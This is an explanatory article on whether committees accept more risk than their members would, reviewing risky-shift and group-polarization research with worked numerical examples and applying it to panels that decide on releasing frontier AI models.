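# Do committees accept more risk than their members would? Risky shift, groupthink and decisions to release frontier AI

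## What it means for a group to take more risk than its members

Committees make many of the decisions that could go badly wrong. Jagau and Offerman (2018) give the examples of company boards, political committees and a mountaineering party deciding whether to make the final ascent. *Risk acceptance* means that the group goes ahead knowing that some risk remains. The risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place is the *residual risk*.

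A panel that advises a drug regulator, for example, might review trials showing that a new medicine works but damages the liver of one patient in a thousand. A warning on the label and regular blood tests would catch some of those cases early, and the panel has to judge whether the medicine's benefits justify the remaining risk. A jury is in a similar position. Rules of evidence and cross-examination reduce the chance that an innocent person goes to prison but cannot eliminate it, and jurors who vote to convict accept the remaining chance. A *release committee* recommends or decides whether a developer should release an AI model. It might consider a test in which the model helped users break into computer systems, a description of the filters that should block such requests, and an estimate of how many get through. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has committees of this kind.

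The members of all these bodies arrive with their own opinions. The question is whether they accept more risk together than they would separately, and what determines this. Eliaz, Ray and Razin recall in *Choice Shifts in Groups* that the received view was that groups favoured compromise and caution, until James Stoner's 1961 experiments found groups choosing the riskier course. Other researchers later found groups that moved towards caution.

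### The baseline problem

To claim that a committee took more risk than its members, we need one figure for the risk the committee accepted and another for the risk its members would accept. The second figure is harder to get because the members disagree, while the committee made a single decision.

Suppose a committee of five is considering a risky course of action. Before any discussion, each member privately writes down the lowest chance of success, out of ten, that he or she would accept. The answers are 3, 5, 5, 7 and 9. A lower number means more willingness to take the risk. The member who wrote 3, for example, would go ahead with a three in ten chance of success. The mean is 5.8, and the median, or middle answer, is 5. The members then discuss the decision and settle on 5.

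This committee has shifted towards risk by 0.8 of a tenth, or eight percentage points, if its decision is compared with the mean of its members' answers, but it has not shifted at all if the comparison is with the median. The difference comes from the one member who wrote 9, which raises the mean but not the median, so a shift can appear even if nobody changed their mind. If that member had written 7, the mean would have been 5.4 and the shift half as large, although the group would have reached the same decision.

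Other baselines give other answers again:

| Baseline | Value | Shift when the group settles on 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five members | 5.8 | 0.8 towards risk |
| Median of the five members | 5 | None |
| Most informed member, if that member wrote 9 | 9 | 4 towards risk |
| Most informed member, if that member wrote 3 | 3 | 2 towards caution |
| The chair deciding alone, if the chair wrote 7 | 7 | 2 towards risk |

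These baselines suit different purposes. If the member who wrote 9 is the only one who has read the raw test data, a gap of four tenths is alarming, whatever the median is. The chair's answer matters to an organisation that is considering replacing the committee with one decision-maker.

The choice between mean and median can also change how an observer describes a vote. Suppose the real chance of success is 5.5 in ten. Three of the five members would go ahead at those odds, so a majority vote approves, even though the members require 5.8 on average. An observer who uses the mean will report that the committee took more risk than its members wanted, while one who uses the median will report that it did what most of them wanted.

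Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2009), in *Group versus individual decision-making*, argue that whether a group has shifted always depends on a prior assumption about how groups combine their members' preferences. If each member has a favourite answer and likes the others less the further they lie from it, majority voting leads to the median. In the example, at least three of the five members prefer 5 to any proposal above it, and at least four prefer 5 to any proposal below it, so 5 wins every such vote. When opinions are lopsided, so that the mean and the median differ, comparing averages will then show a "shift" even though people behave in the group just as they do alone. Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak point out that most of the research on group shifts compares averages.

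Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak then measured how much this matters in *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*. They put people into groups of five in a laboratory at Harvard Business School and gave them ten choices between two lotteries. The risky lottery paid $11.50 or $0.30 and the safe one paid $6.00 or $4.80. The chance of the higher prize rose from zero to nine in ten over the ten choices. Each member first told a research assistant in private what they would choose for the group. The group then talked freely, with no experimenter in the room and no voting rule, and made a joint choice. Any of these individual or joint choices could determine everyone's pay, so members had reason to take both stages seriously.

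Individuals made an average of 6.31 safe choices out of ten, compared with 6.44 for the median members and 6.41 for the groups. The groups were therefore more cautious than the mean (p = 0.037, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference), but did not differ detectably from the median (p = 0.449). The economists suggest that this may be why some earlier experiments found groups moving towards risk and others found them moving towards caution, because the median person is more cautious than the mean in some lottery problems and less cautious in others. The same can happen in the five-member example. Reflecting its answers around the middle of the scale, to 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7, lowers the mean to 4.2, so a group that still settles on the median of 5 now shows a cautious shift of 0.8.

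Ambrus and colleagues estimated how much weight each position in the group carried in the lottery task. The median member influenced the group's choice, but so did the most cautious member and the one next to the median on the riskier side, whose effects roughly cancelled out. Groups also varied less than individuals did, with a standard deviation of 0.86 safe choices against 1.30, mainly because they curbed extreme opinions. If one person picked at random from the five-member committee decided alone, they would require 5.8 on average, but they could be the one who wrote 3. A committee may therefore protect an organisation against its boldest member even if it is no more cautious than its average member.

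The word "alone" is also ambiguous, because a person can decide alone about their own money or on behalf of the group. In their last session, the economists asked people to make both kinds of decision, and people made 6.56 safe choices for themselves but only 6.29 for the group. The sample was small and the difference of 0.27 could be chance, but it is larger than the 0.10 gap between individuals and groups in the main comparison, and it runs in the opposite direction. A study that compares what people do with their own stakes with what committees do with everyone's may therefore be measuring the effect of the change in stakes rather than anything about committees.

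For a committee that votes by majority, the median seems a better baseline than the mean. The members' votes would produce the median without any discussion, so a shift away from it needs an explanation other than the voting rule. The mean is still hard to avoid because so many experimenters have used it.

### Choice shift and group polarization

A *choice shift* is the difference between a group's decision and the mean of its members' decisions before discussion. It is a *risky shift* if the group accepts more risk than that mean, and a *cautious shift* if it accepts less. Because this usual definition takes the mean as its baseline, it has the problem just described.

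*Group polarization* is the movement of members' own opinions, after discussion, further in the direction they already leaned on average. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, notes that researchers often conflate it with choice shift, although one can observe a group's decision without knowing what its members privately think afterwards. Hinsz and Davis, in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, found support in their results for treating polarization as a change in individuals and choice shift as a change at the group level.

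The five-member committee shows why the separation is useful. On a scale from 1 to 9 the middle is 5, so members with a mean of 5.8 lean slightly towards caution. Polarization would move them further up the scale, towards 7. Instead the group settled on 5, which is both a risky shift from the mean and a move to the middle of the scale. Sunstein judges the direction of the lean by the median, and by that test this committee did not lean either way to begin with. He adds that "extreme" in these experiments means only nearer to the end of the experimenter's scale. A group that moves from 7 to 9 has become more extreme even if 9 is the sensible answer.

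Sunstein also gives a courtroom example. Before deliberating, jurors write down the punitive damages they think a negligent company should pay, and their figures have a mean of $1.5 million and a median of $1 million. If the jury then awards $1.2 million, it has shifted upward relative to the median but downward relative to the mean. He expects the award to exceed the median and perhaps the mean as well, which would be an upward shift by either measure.

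Some researchers define these terms differently, and the differences are large enough to mislead. *Choice Shift and Group Polarization* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 2011) defines a choice shift as a change in the members' mean attitude between the start and the end of the discussion. Eliaz and colleagues define it by how an individual votes. In their model, a person who is indifferent between the risky and the safe option when choosing alone shows a risky shift if they strictly prefer to vote for the risky option as a member of the group. It is not obvious why anyone would do this, because a vote affects the result only when it is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome given how everyone else votes, and in that case the member faces the same choice as a person deciding alone. By Eliaz and colleagues' definition, the committee that settled on 5 may contain no choice shift.

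*Groupthink* and *escalation of commitment* often come up in the same discussions. Groupthink is Irving Janis's model in which a close-knit group's wish to agree replaces critical judgment and leads to bad decisions. It is a claim about why a group errs, whereas a choice shift is only a measured difference and can occur without any pressure to agree. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course because much has already gone into it. A person deciding alone can do this too.

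### Why more risk is not the same as a worse decision

A body that approves or refuses things can make a *false approval*, by approving something unsafe, or a *false rejection*, by refusing something safe. When a drug panel makes a false rejection, patients go without a medicine that would have helped them. When a release committee makes one, people who defend computer systems might go without a tool for finding flaws. A jury's closest equivalent to a false approval is convicting an innocent person.

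How much risk a committee should accept depends on how much is lost through each of these mistakes. Let A be the loss from a false approval, R the loss from a false rejection, and p the probability that the product is safe. The expected loss is (1 − p)A if the committee approves and pR if it refuses, so approval is better when p is greater than A/(A + R). If the two losses are equal, the committee should approve when p is above 0.5. If the loss from a false approval is nine times as large, it should approve only when p is above 0.9.

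If a false approval is as bad as a false rejection, the committee that settled on 5 got the threshold right, and the member who wrote 9 was far too cautious. If a false approval is nine times as bad, that member was right and everybody else was reckless. The mean of 5.8 would be correct only if a false approval were about 1.4 times as bad. The members' opinions cannot settle which of these is the case, so a risky shift by itself cannot show that a committee has decided badly. A single accident cannot show this either, because a committee that approves a series of products, each with a 95% chance of being safe, should expect about one in twenty to prove unsafe even if its estimates are perfect.

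Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, argue that a judgment can be called biased only by comparison with a standard. They measure how far individuals' choices are from the standard, do the same for groups, and take the difference. Suppose that 60% of individuals would choose a gamble over a sure thing. If five of them, drawn at random, decide by majority vote, the group will choose the gamble about 68% of the time, because majority voting amplifies the more common preference. If the gamble and the sure thing are equally good, so that the standard is an even split, individuals are 10 percentage points off and groups are 18 off, so the groups are more biased. But if the gamble is plainly better, so that everyone should take it, individuals are 40 points off and groups only 32. The vote and the shift towards risk are the same in both cases, and only the standard differs. After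 reviewing the experiments, Kerr and colleagues concluded that whether groups or individuals are more biased depends on the size of the group, the kind of bias, how strong it is in individuals, and most of all how the group combines its members' opinions into a decision.

So far the members have differed only in how much risk they will bear, but they may also know different things. Eliaz and colleagues therefore separate the pooling of preferences from the pooling of information. Pooled information can justify a very large shift. Suppose five members each start out thinking there is an even chance that a product is safe, and each sees the result of a different, independent test that is right 70% of the time. All five results are reassuring. Each member alone now puts the chance of safety at 70% and would reject the product, because all of them require at least 90%. When they share their results,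 each test multiplies the odds of safety by 7/3, and the five together raise the odds to about 69 to 1, a probability of almost 99%. The committee unanimously approves a product that every member would have rejected alone, and it is right to do so by the members' own standard. If all five had read the same test report, however, discussion would leave the figure at 70%, and a committee that became more than 90% confident would have accepted the extra risk for no reason.

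## The risky-shift experiments of the 1960s

Research on risky shifts began with Stoner's (1961) master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. Male graduate students of industrial management judged a set of risky cases, first alone and then in groups, and the groups accepted more risk.

A shift towards risk had seemed the least likely result, according to *The Risky Shift*, a University of Sussex teaching note on the early experiments. William Whyte had argued in his 1956 book *The Organization Man* that committees push organisations towards conservative choices, perhaps because nobody wants to look foolhardy in front of colleagues. Some psychologists expected a group to settle near the average of its members' opinions, since that compromise would spare everyone a large concession. The shift became one of the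 most intensively researched topics in social psychology during the 1960s, according to the same note.

### The choice dilemmas questionnaire

Stoner's cases came from the *choice dilemmas questionnaire*, a set of twelve short stories in which a character must choose between a safe option and a riskier one that would be better if it worked. The best-known story, reprinted in *Group polarisation and risky decisions* by the investment professionals' body CFA UK, is about Mr A, a married engineer with one child. He has worked for a large manufacturing company for five years and can stay for life, with a modest salary and a generous pension. He could leave for a new company that offers better pay and perhaps a share in the ownership, but it might fail. A second story, in UBC Sauder's *Choice Dilemmas Questionnaire (CDQ)*, is about Mr B, who has a severe heart condition. He must either give up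 many of his strongest habits or have an operation that could kill him.

The reader imagines advising the character and marks the lowest chance of success at which the risky option would be worth taking. For Mr A, this is the chance that the new company will prove financially sound. The standard form offers 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 in ten, plus a box, scored as 10, for readers who would refuse the risky option whatever the odds. A lower score means the reader accepts more risk. Researchers usually added up or averaged the scores over all twelve stories.

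Stoner's result was open to doubt because his participants were future managers, who might think boldness a virtue in their profession and avoid looking timid in front of one another. Bem, Kogan and Wallach (1962), in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, therefore repeated the experiment with men and women who had no such reason to value risk. The participants answered the twelve stories alone, discussed them until the group agreed on an answer to each, and then gave their private answers again. The researchers collected another set of answers two to six weeks later. A comparison group answered the questionnaire twice without discussion.

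The groups' answers were riskier than the average of their members' first answers. The members' private answers afterwards had shifted by the same amount, and the shift was still there two to six weeks later. People who had not discussed the stories did not shift, so familiarity with the questionnaire cannot explain the result. Politeness cannot explain it either, because members who had merely gone along with the group could have returned to their first answers in private. Members who had started out more willing to take risks also had more influence on the discussion, according to the other members.

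However, the private answers do not remove the baseline problem. If all five members of the committee that settled on its median of 5 had then adopted 5 as their own opinion, the mean of their private answers would also have fallen, and it might have stayed at 5 for weeks.

### Harder questions for higher pay

People advising Mr A risk nothing themselves, and they may take more risks with an imaginary engineer's career than with their own money. The same three psychologists tested this in the summer of 1962. For *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups* (Wallach, Kogan and Bem, 1963), they recruited 336 undergraduates at the University of Colorado, half of them women, and told them they could earn up to $15 in an hour by answering ten questions from old college entrance examinations.

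The students chose how hard each question would be. The easiest questions, which 10% of a national sample had failed, paid 17 cents for a correct answer. The hardest, which 90% had failed, paid $1.50. A wrong answer paid nothing. The psychologists set the prizes so that the expected value, which is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, was about 15 cents at every level. A student who chose a harder question therefore accepted a greater chance of failure without any gain in average earnings.

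Students sat in groups of three with strangers of their own sex. All of them first tried practice questions, saw the correct answers, and privately chose a difficulty level for each of the first five paid questions. The men's choices averaged 69.7%, so they already preferred questions that most people fail. The rules for the other five questions depended on the condition. Nobody answered a paid question until all ten choices were complete, so early winnings could not affect later choices. When one man answered for all three, each of them won the full prize if he was right and nothing if he was wrong.

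The table shows how much the difficulty of the men's questions changed between the first five and the last five. Where a group chose the difficulty, the table compares its choice with the mean of its three members' earlier choices.

| Who chose the difficulty | Who answered | Shift (percentage points) | Shift beyond the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each man alone (control) | Each man, for himself | +2.4 | n/a |
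| The group, unanimously | Each man, for himself | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| Each man alone | One man drawn by lot, for all three | −1.6 | −4.0 |
| The group, unanimously | One man drawn by lot, for all three | +9.4 | +7.0 |
| The group, unanimously | One man the group picked, for all three | +12.5 | +10.1 |

The second row is the simplest test of whether reaching a decision together increases risk-taking, but its result is the weakest. The difference of 3.2 points was significant at the 5% level only because the psychologists tested for a shift in one direction rather than in either direction. The baseline is again the mean, so some of the shift could also come from groups that simply settled on their median member's choice.

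The two conditions with a lottery provide better evidence. In both, one man drawn at random answered for everyone, and the men knew this when they chose the difficulty. Men who chose alone became slightly more cautious, while groups that talked and agreed became much bolder, a gap of 11 points. An organisation choosing between one person and a committee to make a decision needs this kind of comparison, because the responsibility for other people's money is the same in both conditions. The caution of the men who chose alone contrasts with the small difference Ambrus and colleagues found in their lottery experiment, where people took slightly more risk for the group than for themselves.

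The largest shift is harder to interpret because groups that could pick their own representative could send the best mathematician to the mathematics question and the best reader to the vocabulary question. Such a representative was more likely to succeed at any given level than a man drawn by lot, so these groups could choose harder questions without accepting a greater chance of failure. The difference between these groups and the groups with a lottery was also too small to be statistically significant.

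Half of the participants in the best-known study with real stakes were women, and among them only the groups that picked their own representative shifted clearly towards risk. Wallach and colleagues suggested that money and intellectual success motivated women less than men, and that supporting a chosen representative mattered more to women. The experimenter had noticed that the women seemed to care less about having the most competent member answer than about making sure nobody felt left out. But Wallach and colleagues offered this explanation after seeing the results, and the women in their 1962 experiment had shifted towards risk as the men did.

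The psychologists still thought the result might matter far outside the laboratory. Their example was experts who must judge from ambiguous signals whether an enemy is about to attack, and whose discussion is supposed to restrain rash decisions. But they cautioned against pushing the comparison too far. The prizes are one reason for care, since choosing a harder examination question did not lower the students' expected winnings. Even blind guessing on the hardest question was a good bet, because each question had five possible answers and a one-in-five chance of $1.50 is worth 30 cents. The psychologists reported that no group raised this point.

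Their next experiment attached worse consequences to risk. Bem, Wallach and Kogan (1963), in *Group Decision-Making Under Risk of Aversive Consequences*, told 126 male students that they might take part in research on how odours, sounds and other stimuli affect problem-solving. Some of the stimuli could cause nausea, severe headaches or stomach cramps. The students chose how likely the side effect would be, from 10% to 90%, and the extra pay rose with the risk from $2.80 to $25. Anyone who suffered the side effect would lose the extra pay and go home with a dollar. The average extra pay was about the same at every level, so a student who wanted the best expected outcome had no reason to choose a high risk. The experiment measured only the students' choices, and nobody was exposed to the stimuli.

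Groups of three that discussed the options and agreed on one again chose more risk than their members had chosen separately, and the members' private choices afterwards were riskier too. Other students expected to reveal their choices, to face the side effects with others, or to hold a discussion later. None of these expectations could explain the shift, so the psychologists concluded that the discussion itself had caused it. They believed that discussion spread responsibility among the members, which is one of several competing explanations.

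### Objections to the questionnaire

Most other researchers kept using the twelve stories, and by the early 1970s this had become the main complaint about the field. Belovicz and Finch (1971), in *A Critical Analysis of the "Risky Shift" Phenomenon*, objected that the evidence came almost entirely from one questionnaire and one way of analysing it. They replaced the fixed answers with a continuous scale and used different statistical tests. With the conventional test they found the usual risky shift, but with the new scale and tests, groups did not accept significantly more risk than their average member. They suspected that the shift might occur only when people filled in this questionnaire.

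That conclusion seems too strong. An effect that misses statistical significance may be small rather than absent, and the experiments with examination questions and side effects did not use the questionnaire. But those experiments came from the same three psychologists, and both used summer students at the University of Colorado. Dorwin Cartwright, a social psychologist who reviewed the choice-dilemma research in 1971, later wrote in *Contemporary Social Psychology in Historical Perspective* (1979) that research relying on a single technique is "especially vulnerable to methodological artifacts and theoretical preconceptions".

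Averaging over the stories creates one such artefact. Suppose that discussion moves groups one point towards risk on eight of the stories and one point towards caution on the other four. The total is then four points riskier, and a researcher who looks only at the total will report a risky shift. If two of the eight stories were replaced with two of the other kind, the total would not change. The overall result therefore depends on which stories the questionnaire contains, and some do produce caution. Stoner went on to study shifts in both directions in his doctoral thesis, *The effect of general values on cautious and risky shifts* (1967).

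The objection that the stakes were imaginary has less support. In *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds*, a thesis at Michigan State University, Runyan had groups agree on a gamble on behalf of an outsider, who was real for some groups and hypothetical for others. Whether the outsider was real made no difference to the risk they chose. But groups of friends took more risk than groups of strangers, and groups whose decision was only advisory took more than groups whose decision was binding. The second difference is relevant to studies of expert panels, since many panels advise an official who can overrule them.

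Jim Blascovich, Gerald Ginsburg and colleagues studied the risky shift in people playing blackjack rather than answering a questionnaire, and one of their papers dealt specifically with play for money. The reference list of Millisecond's *Blackjack*, a version of the game for psychology experiments, includes this work and a 1978 paper by G. S. Sanders, which tried to explain both the shifts towards risk and the shifts towards caution found in gambling.

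The biggest problem with applying the questionnaire to committees that approve or refuse things is that respondents give a threshold, the lowest acceptable chance of success, rather than a decision. The experiment in *Dichotomous choices on life-dilemma problems, subjective expected utility, and the group shift* collected both the threshold and a yes-or-no answer on whether the character should take the risk. Discussion moved the thresholds but hardly changed the yes-or-no answers.

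Suppose discussion lowers the chance of the new company surviving that a reader requires before advising Mr A to join it, from 7 in 10 to 5 in 10. A reader who puts the chance at 8 in 10 would tell him to join both before and after the discussion, and one who puts it at 3 in 10 would tell him to stay both times. The advice changes only if the reader's estimate lies between the two thresholds. A risky shift on the questionnaire may therefore matter a great deal to a committee facing a borderline case but make no difference when the case is clear.

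Experiments in which groups chose between two options did not show a uniform shift either. In *Group Risk-Taking in a Two-Choice Situation*, Zajonc, Wolosin and colleagues kept the expected values constant and varied the odds. Groups were more cautious than individuals when the two probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, but tended towards risk when they were 0.8 and 0.2. The decade's experiments showed that discussion can make people accept more risk, sometimes with money at stake and for weeks afterwards, but not that a group making a yes-or-no decision will usually accept more risk than its members would.

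## How discussion moves a group's position

Wallach, Kogan and Bem believed that groups take more risk because their members share the blame if things go wrong. Other psychologists thought that discussion made people want to be bolder, or gave them new reasons for taking the risk. Experimenters spent much of the 1970s trying to separate these explanations. Economists and sociologists have since shown that a group can shift even if none of these explanations is true, because of how it votes, whom its members listen to, or what each member knows.

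### Diffusion of responsibility

*Diffusion of responsibility* is the idea that each member of a group expects only part of the blame for a bad result, while a person who decides alone expects all of it. If fear of blame makes people cautious, sharing the blame should make them more willing to take risks. In Wallach and colleagues' version, discussion matters because it creates bonds between members, which make it easier for them to share a failure.

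The best evidence for this comes from the lottery conditions in their experiment with examination questions. Responsibility for other people's money seems to have made the men careful until they could share the decision. Runyan's finding that friends took more risk together than strangers did also fits the idea.

However, people shift even when they make no joint decision. In *Discussion arguments, information about others' responses, and risky shift*, Myers, Wong and Murdoch (1971) had students discuss choice dilemmas for three minutes each without having to agree. Each student then marked a private answer, for which nobody else was responsible, and the answers still shifted. Bem, Wallach and Kogan's own experiment with side effects also raises doubt about shared responsibility as the explanation, because students who expected to face the side effects with others did not become bolder.

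Diffusion of responsibility also predicts shifts only towards risk, because people who bear a smaller share of the blame should be more willing to take risks. Yet groups regularly become more cautious after discussing some stories. Diffusion of responsibility may add to a risky shift when members fear blame, but it cannot explain group shifts in general.

### Social comparison

The social psychologist Roger Brown proposed in his 1965 textbook *Social Psychology* that people often admire risk-taking and like to think they are at least as bold as their peers. Suppose a reader of Mr A's story marks 3 in 10 and assumes that most people would want better odds. She then learns in the discussion that several others also marked 3, and one marked 1. Her answer is only average, so she has to lower it if she wants to be bolder than most, as she thought she was. In a story where people admire prudence,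 such as one about a parent's savings, the same process would move them towards caution. Psychologists call this adjustment to other people's positions *social comparison*.

Myers and colleagues found the misperception that Brown's idea requires. On three stories that usually produce a risky shift, students thought they would accept more risk than their peers. Their own answers averaged about 3.4, but they guessed that others at their college would average about 4.5. On three stories that usually produce caution, they tended to think themselves slightly more cautious than their peers.

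The psychologists then divided the students into 30 groups, most with five members. In ten groups, the members announced their answers in turn without discussion. In another ten, they discussed the arguments without revealing their answers, and in the last ten they shared both answers and arguments. If social comparison causes the shift, hearing the answers should be enough to produce it.

| What the group did | Shift towards risk on the risky stories | Shift towards caution on the cautious stories | Total |
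|---|---|---|---|
| Announced answers only | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Discussed arguments only | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Announced answers and discussed arguments | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding. All three totals were statistically significant, so hearing other people's answers moved the students a little. The shift was almost three times as large in the groups that heard only arguments, but each condition had ten groups, so the differences between conditions could be due to chance.

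Another result is harder to reconcile with social comparison. Once Myers and colleagues allowed for the students' first answers, how much students had overestimated their boldness relative to their peers was almost unrelated to how far they moved, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.12. If social comparison drove the shift, the students who overestimated most should have moved furthest, because they had the most catching up to do.

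A defender of social comparison could reply that people can infer one another's answers from the arguments. To test this, the psychologists asked students who had heard only arguments to guess their group members' first answers. The guesses were off by 2.11 points on average, little better than the 2.39 points by which guesses about students in other groups would have been off. But these students had learned that the average student was bolder than they had thought, and Myers and colleagues could not tell whether learning this caused the shift or resulted from it.

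### Persuasive arguments

The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur argued that people change position because they hear new arguments. According to their *persuasive arguments theory*, each person forms an opinion by weighing the arguments that come to mind. If most of the group's arguments favour one side, discussion tends to give everyone more arguments for that side.

Suppose there are six arguments for taking a risk and three against, all equally strong. Each of five members has thought of two arguments for and one against, so each leans towards risk by one argument. If they have thought of all nine between them and share them in the discussion, everyone then leans towards risk by three arguments. If all five had thought of the same three arguments, the discussion would give them no reason to move.

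This example assumes that people add arguments up. If they averaged them instead, nobody would shift, because two-thirds of the arguments would favour risk both before and after the discussion. In an experiment, Hinsz and Davis found that both the number of arguments and their persuasiveness affected the shift, and that a version of the theory based on a weighted average was incomplete because it left out the number of arguments.

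Social comparison and persuasive arguments theory make opposite predictions about groups that start out divided into two opposing camps of similar size. Under social comparison, the camps should move further apart, each becoming more extreme in its own direction. Under persuasive arguments theory, they should move closer together, because each camp hears arguments it had not considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments that put 455 undergraduates into such groups. The camps moved a long way towards each other, and the usual polarization also appeared but was small by comparison.

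The theory less clearly explains the students who shifted after hearing only numbers. Its defenders reply that people who learn that somebody chose differently think of reasons why, and so persuade themselves. Burnstein and Vinokur went further in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* and argued that social comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization. They were answering Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who thought that comparison motivated people to shift and arguments made shifting easier. The reply about self-persuasion is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any information about other people might prompt someone to think of an argument.

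Repetition can also make people more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. People who repeatedly expressed their own view became more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. Because repeating an argument adds no new reasons, a long discussion can produce a large shift without much new information.

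In *Group Polarization: A Critical Review and Meta-Analysis* (1986), Daniel Isenberg compared the evidence for the two main theories, persuasive arguments and social comparison. He combined 33 independent tests from 21 articles published between 1974 and 1982. The average correlation with the shift was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and about 0.44 for social comparison, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. Isenberg concluded that the two processes work together and that arguments usually have the larger effect.

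This does not show that arguments matter more in a real committee, because the size of an effect depends partly on how strongly the experimenters varied its cause. An experimenter who gives some people many good arguments and others none will probably find a larger effect than one who reads out a few numbers. Arguments also seem to have more influence when the question has a correct answer and people respond privately, while social pressure has more when the question is one of taste or values and people respond in public. An advisory panel that votes openly on whether a benefit is worth a risk combines features of both situations.

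### Self-categorization

*Self-categorization theory* holds that people think of themselves as members of groups and conform to the position they see as most typical of their own group. That position is the one that best distinguishes their group from whichever other group they have in mind, so it can be more extreme than their group's average.

Supporters of the theory measure how typical a member is by dividing the member's average distance from the other group by their average distance from the rest of their own group. The member with the highest ratio is the most typical. If the committee whose members required chances of 3, 5, 5, 7 and 9 in ten compares itself with a reckless rival whose members all wrote 1, the member who wrote 7 is 6 points from the rival and on average 2.5 points from the other committee members, a ratio of 2.4. Nobody else's ratio is above 2. If members conform to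 the most typical position, the committee will move from its mean of 5.8 towards 7. If it instead compares itself with a group that would refuse at any odds, scored as 10, the most typical answer is 5, and the committee will move towards risk.

Michael Hogg, John Turner and Barbara Davidson tested this in 1990 with risky, neutral and cautious choice dilemmas. They predicted that a group facing a riskier group would become more cautious, that one facing a more cautious group would become riskier, and that one between the two would settle on its own mean. The results supported these predictions. But most of the earlier experiments had no rival group, so the theory explains them only if members compared themselves with people they imagined. The theory may apply better to committees with a clear rival, such as two regulators with different reputations.

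### Voting and unequal influence

Majority voting alone can shift a group's position, without any of these processes. In the earlier example of the gamble, each of five members independently favours the risk with probability 0.6. All five favour it with probability 0.078, exactly four with probability 0.259 and exactly three with probability 0.346, so a majority favours it 68.3% of the time. With nine members, this rises to 73.3%. If each of five members instead favours the risk with probability 0.4, a majority favours it only 31.7% of the time, which is a shift towards caution.

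A voting rule can shift a group's position even if the members never speak to one another. According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*, a 1978 review by David Myers and Helmut Lamm listed group decision rules among the leading theories of the early research. But a voting rule cannot change what people think in private, so it does not explain why the students in the 1962 choice-dilemma experiment still gave riskier answers weeks after their discussion.

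Unequal influence can change private opinions as well. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, each member repeatedly adjusts their opinion towards what they hear but may also hold on to their starting point:

yᵢ(t + 1) = aᵢ[wᵢ₁y₁(t) + … + wᵢₙyₙ(t)] + (1 − aᵢ)yᵢ(0)

Here yᵢ(t) is member i's opinion after t rounds of discussion, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that member i gives to member j. The weights that each member gives out add up to 1. The number aᵢ measures how open member i is to influence, from 0 for someone who never moves to 1 for someone who keeps nothing of their first opinion. When the opinions settle, the group's mean is a weighted average of the members' first opinions:

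final mean = v₁y₁(0) + … + vₙyₙ(0)

The weight vⱼ is member j's total influence on the group, including influence that passes through other people. If everyone has equal influence, the mean does not change.

Suppose all five committee members, including the one who wrote 3, give that member a weight of 0.4 and each of the other four a weight of 0.15. If they are fully open to influence, they all end up at 0.4 × 3 + 0.15 × (5 + 5 + 7 + 9) = 5.1. The initial mean was 5.8, so the group has shifted 0.7 points towards risk. If the member who wrote 9 had the weight of 0.4 instead, the group would end up at 6.6, a shift of 0.8 points towards caution. If everyone were only half open, with aᵢ = 0.5, they would still disagree at the end, and in the first case their mean would be 5.45.

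In an earlier solo paper, Friedkin argues that choice shifts occur everywhere because group members everywhere have unequal influence. His account fits the 1962 experiment, in which students rated the bolder members as more influential in the discussion. But the students may have credited influence to whoever turned out to be closest to the group's answer.

People with extreme opinions may also be harder to move. Turner and Smaldino, in *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization*, propose this as a simpler explanation of polarization than the traditional psychological ones. In Friedkin and Johnsen's formula, a completely stubborn member has an aᵢ of 0. If the member who wrote 3 never moves and the other four keep averaging everything they hear, all five eventually reach 3.

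A majority can have the same effect on a minority. If four members wrote 7 and one wrote 3, the mean is 6.2, and it rises to 7 if the dissenter gives in. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) combines this kind of majority influence with pressure to reach a consensus.

In all these examples the group ends up between its boldest and its most cautious member. With the weights in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, if all five members had written 7, they would have stayed at 7. A group that goes further than any of its members needs another explanation, such as shared information.

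### Pooling information

Sobel (2014), in *On the relationship between individual and group decisions*, considers a group whose members all want the same thing but have seen different evidence. Each member first recommends the best action given their own evidence, and then the group pools the evidence and decides. He shows that even a rational group can choose something more extreme than any of its members recommended.

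Suppose five forecasters work in a place where the temperature at this time of year averages 20 degrees. Each has an instrument whose errors are independent of the others', and all five instruments read 26. Each forecaster gives equal weight to the seasonal average and their own reading, and so predicts 23 degrees. When they combine all five readings with the one seasonal average, the best prediction is (20 + 5 × 26)/6 = 25 degrees, which is higher than any of them predicted alone.

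The same thing happens with probabilities. Sobel gives a formula for the group's belief when the members' evidence is independent, meaning that, once the truth is fixed, one member's evidence does not help predict another's. For a product that is either safe or unsafe, it comes to this:

group odds = prior odds × (odds₁/prior odds) × … × (oddsₙ/prior odds)

The prior odds are the odds that the product is safe before anyone looks at the evidence, and odds₁ to oddsₙ are each member's odds afterwards. Dividing each member's odds by the prior odds leaves only what that member's evidence added, so the group counts the prior once rather than once per member.

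Suppose each of five members thinks there is a 70% chance that the product is safe. Their joint conclusion should depend on where those opinions came from.

| Chance of safety before the evidence | Evidence the members saw | What the group should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | All five read the same report | 70% |
| 50% | Three read one report and two read another, independent report | 84% |
| 50% | Each read a different, independent report | 98.6% |
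| 90% | Each read a different, independent report | 1% |

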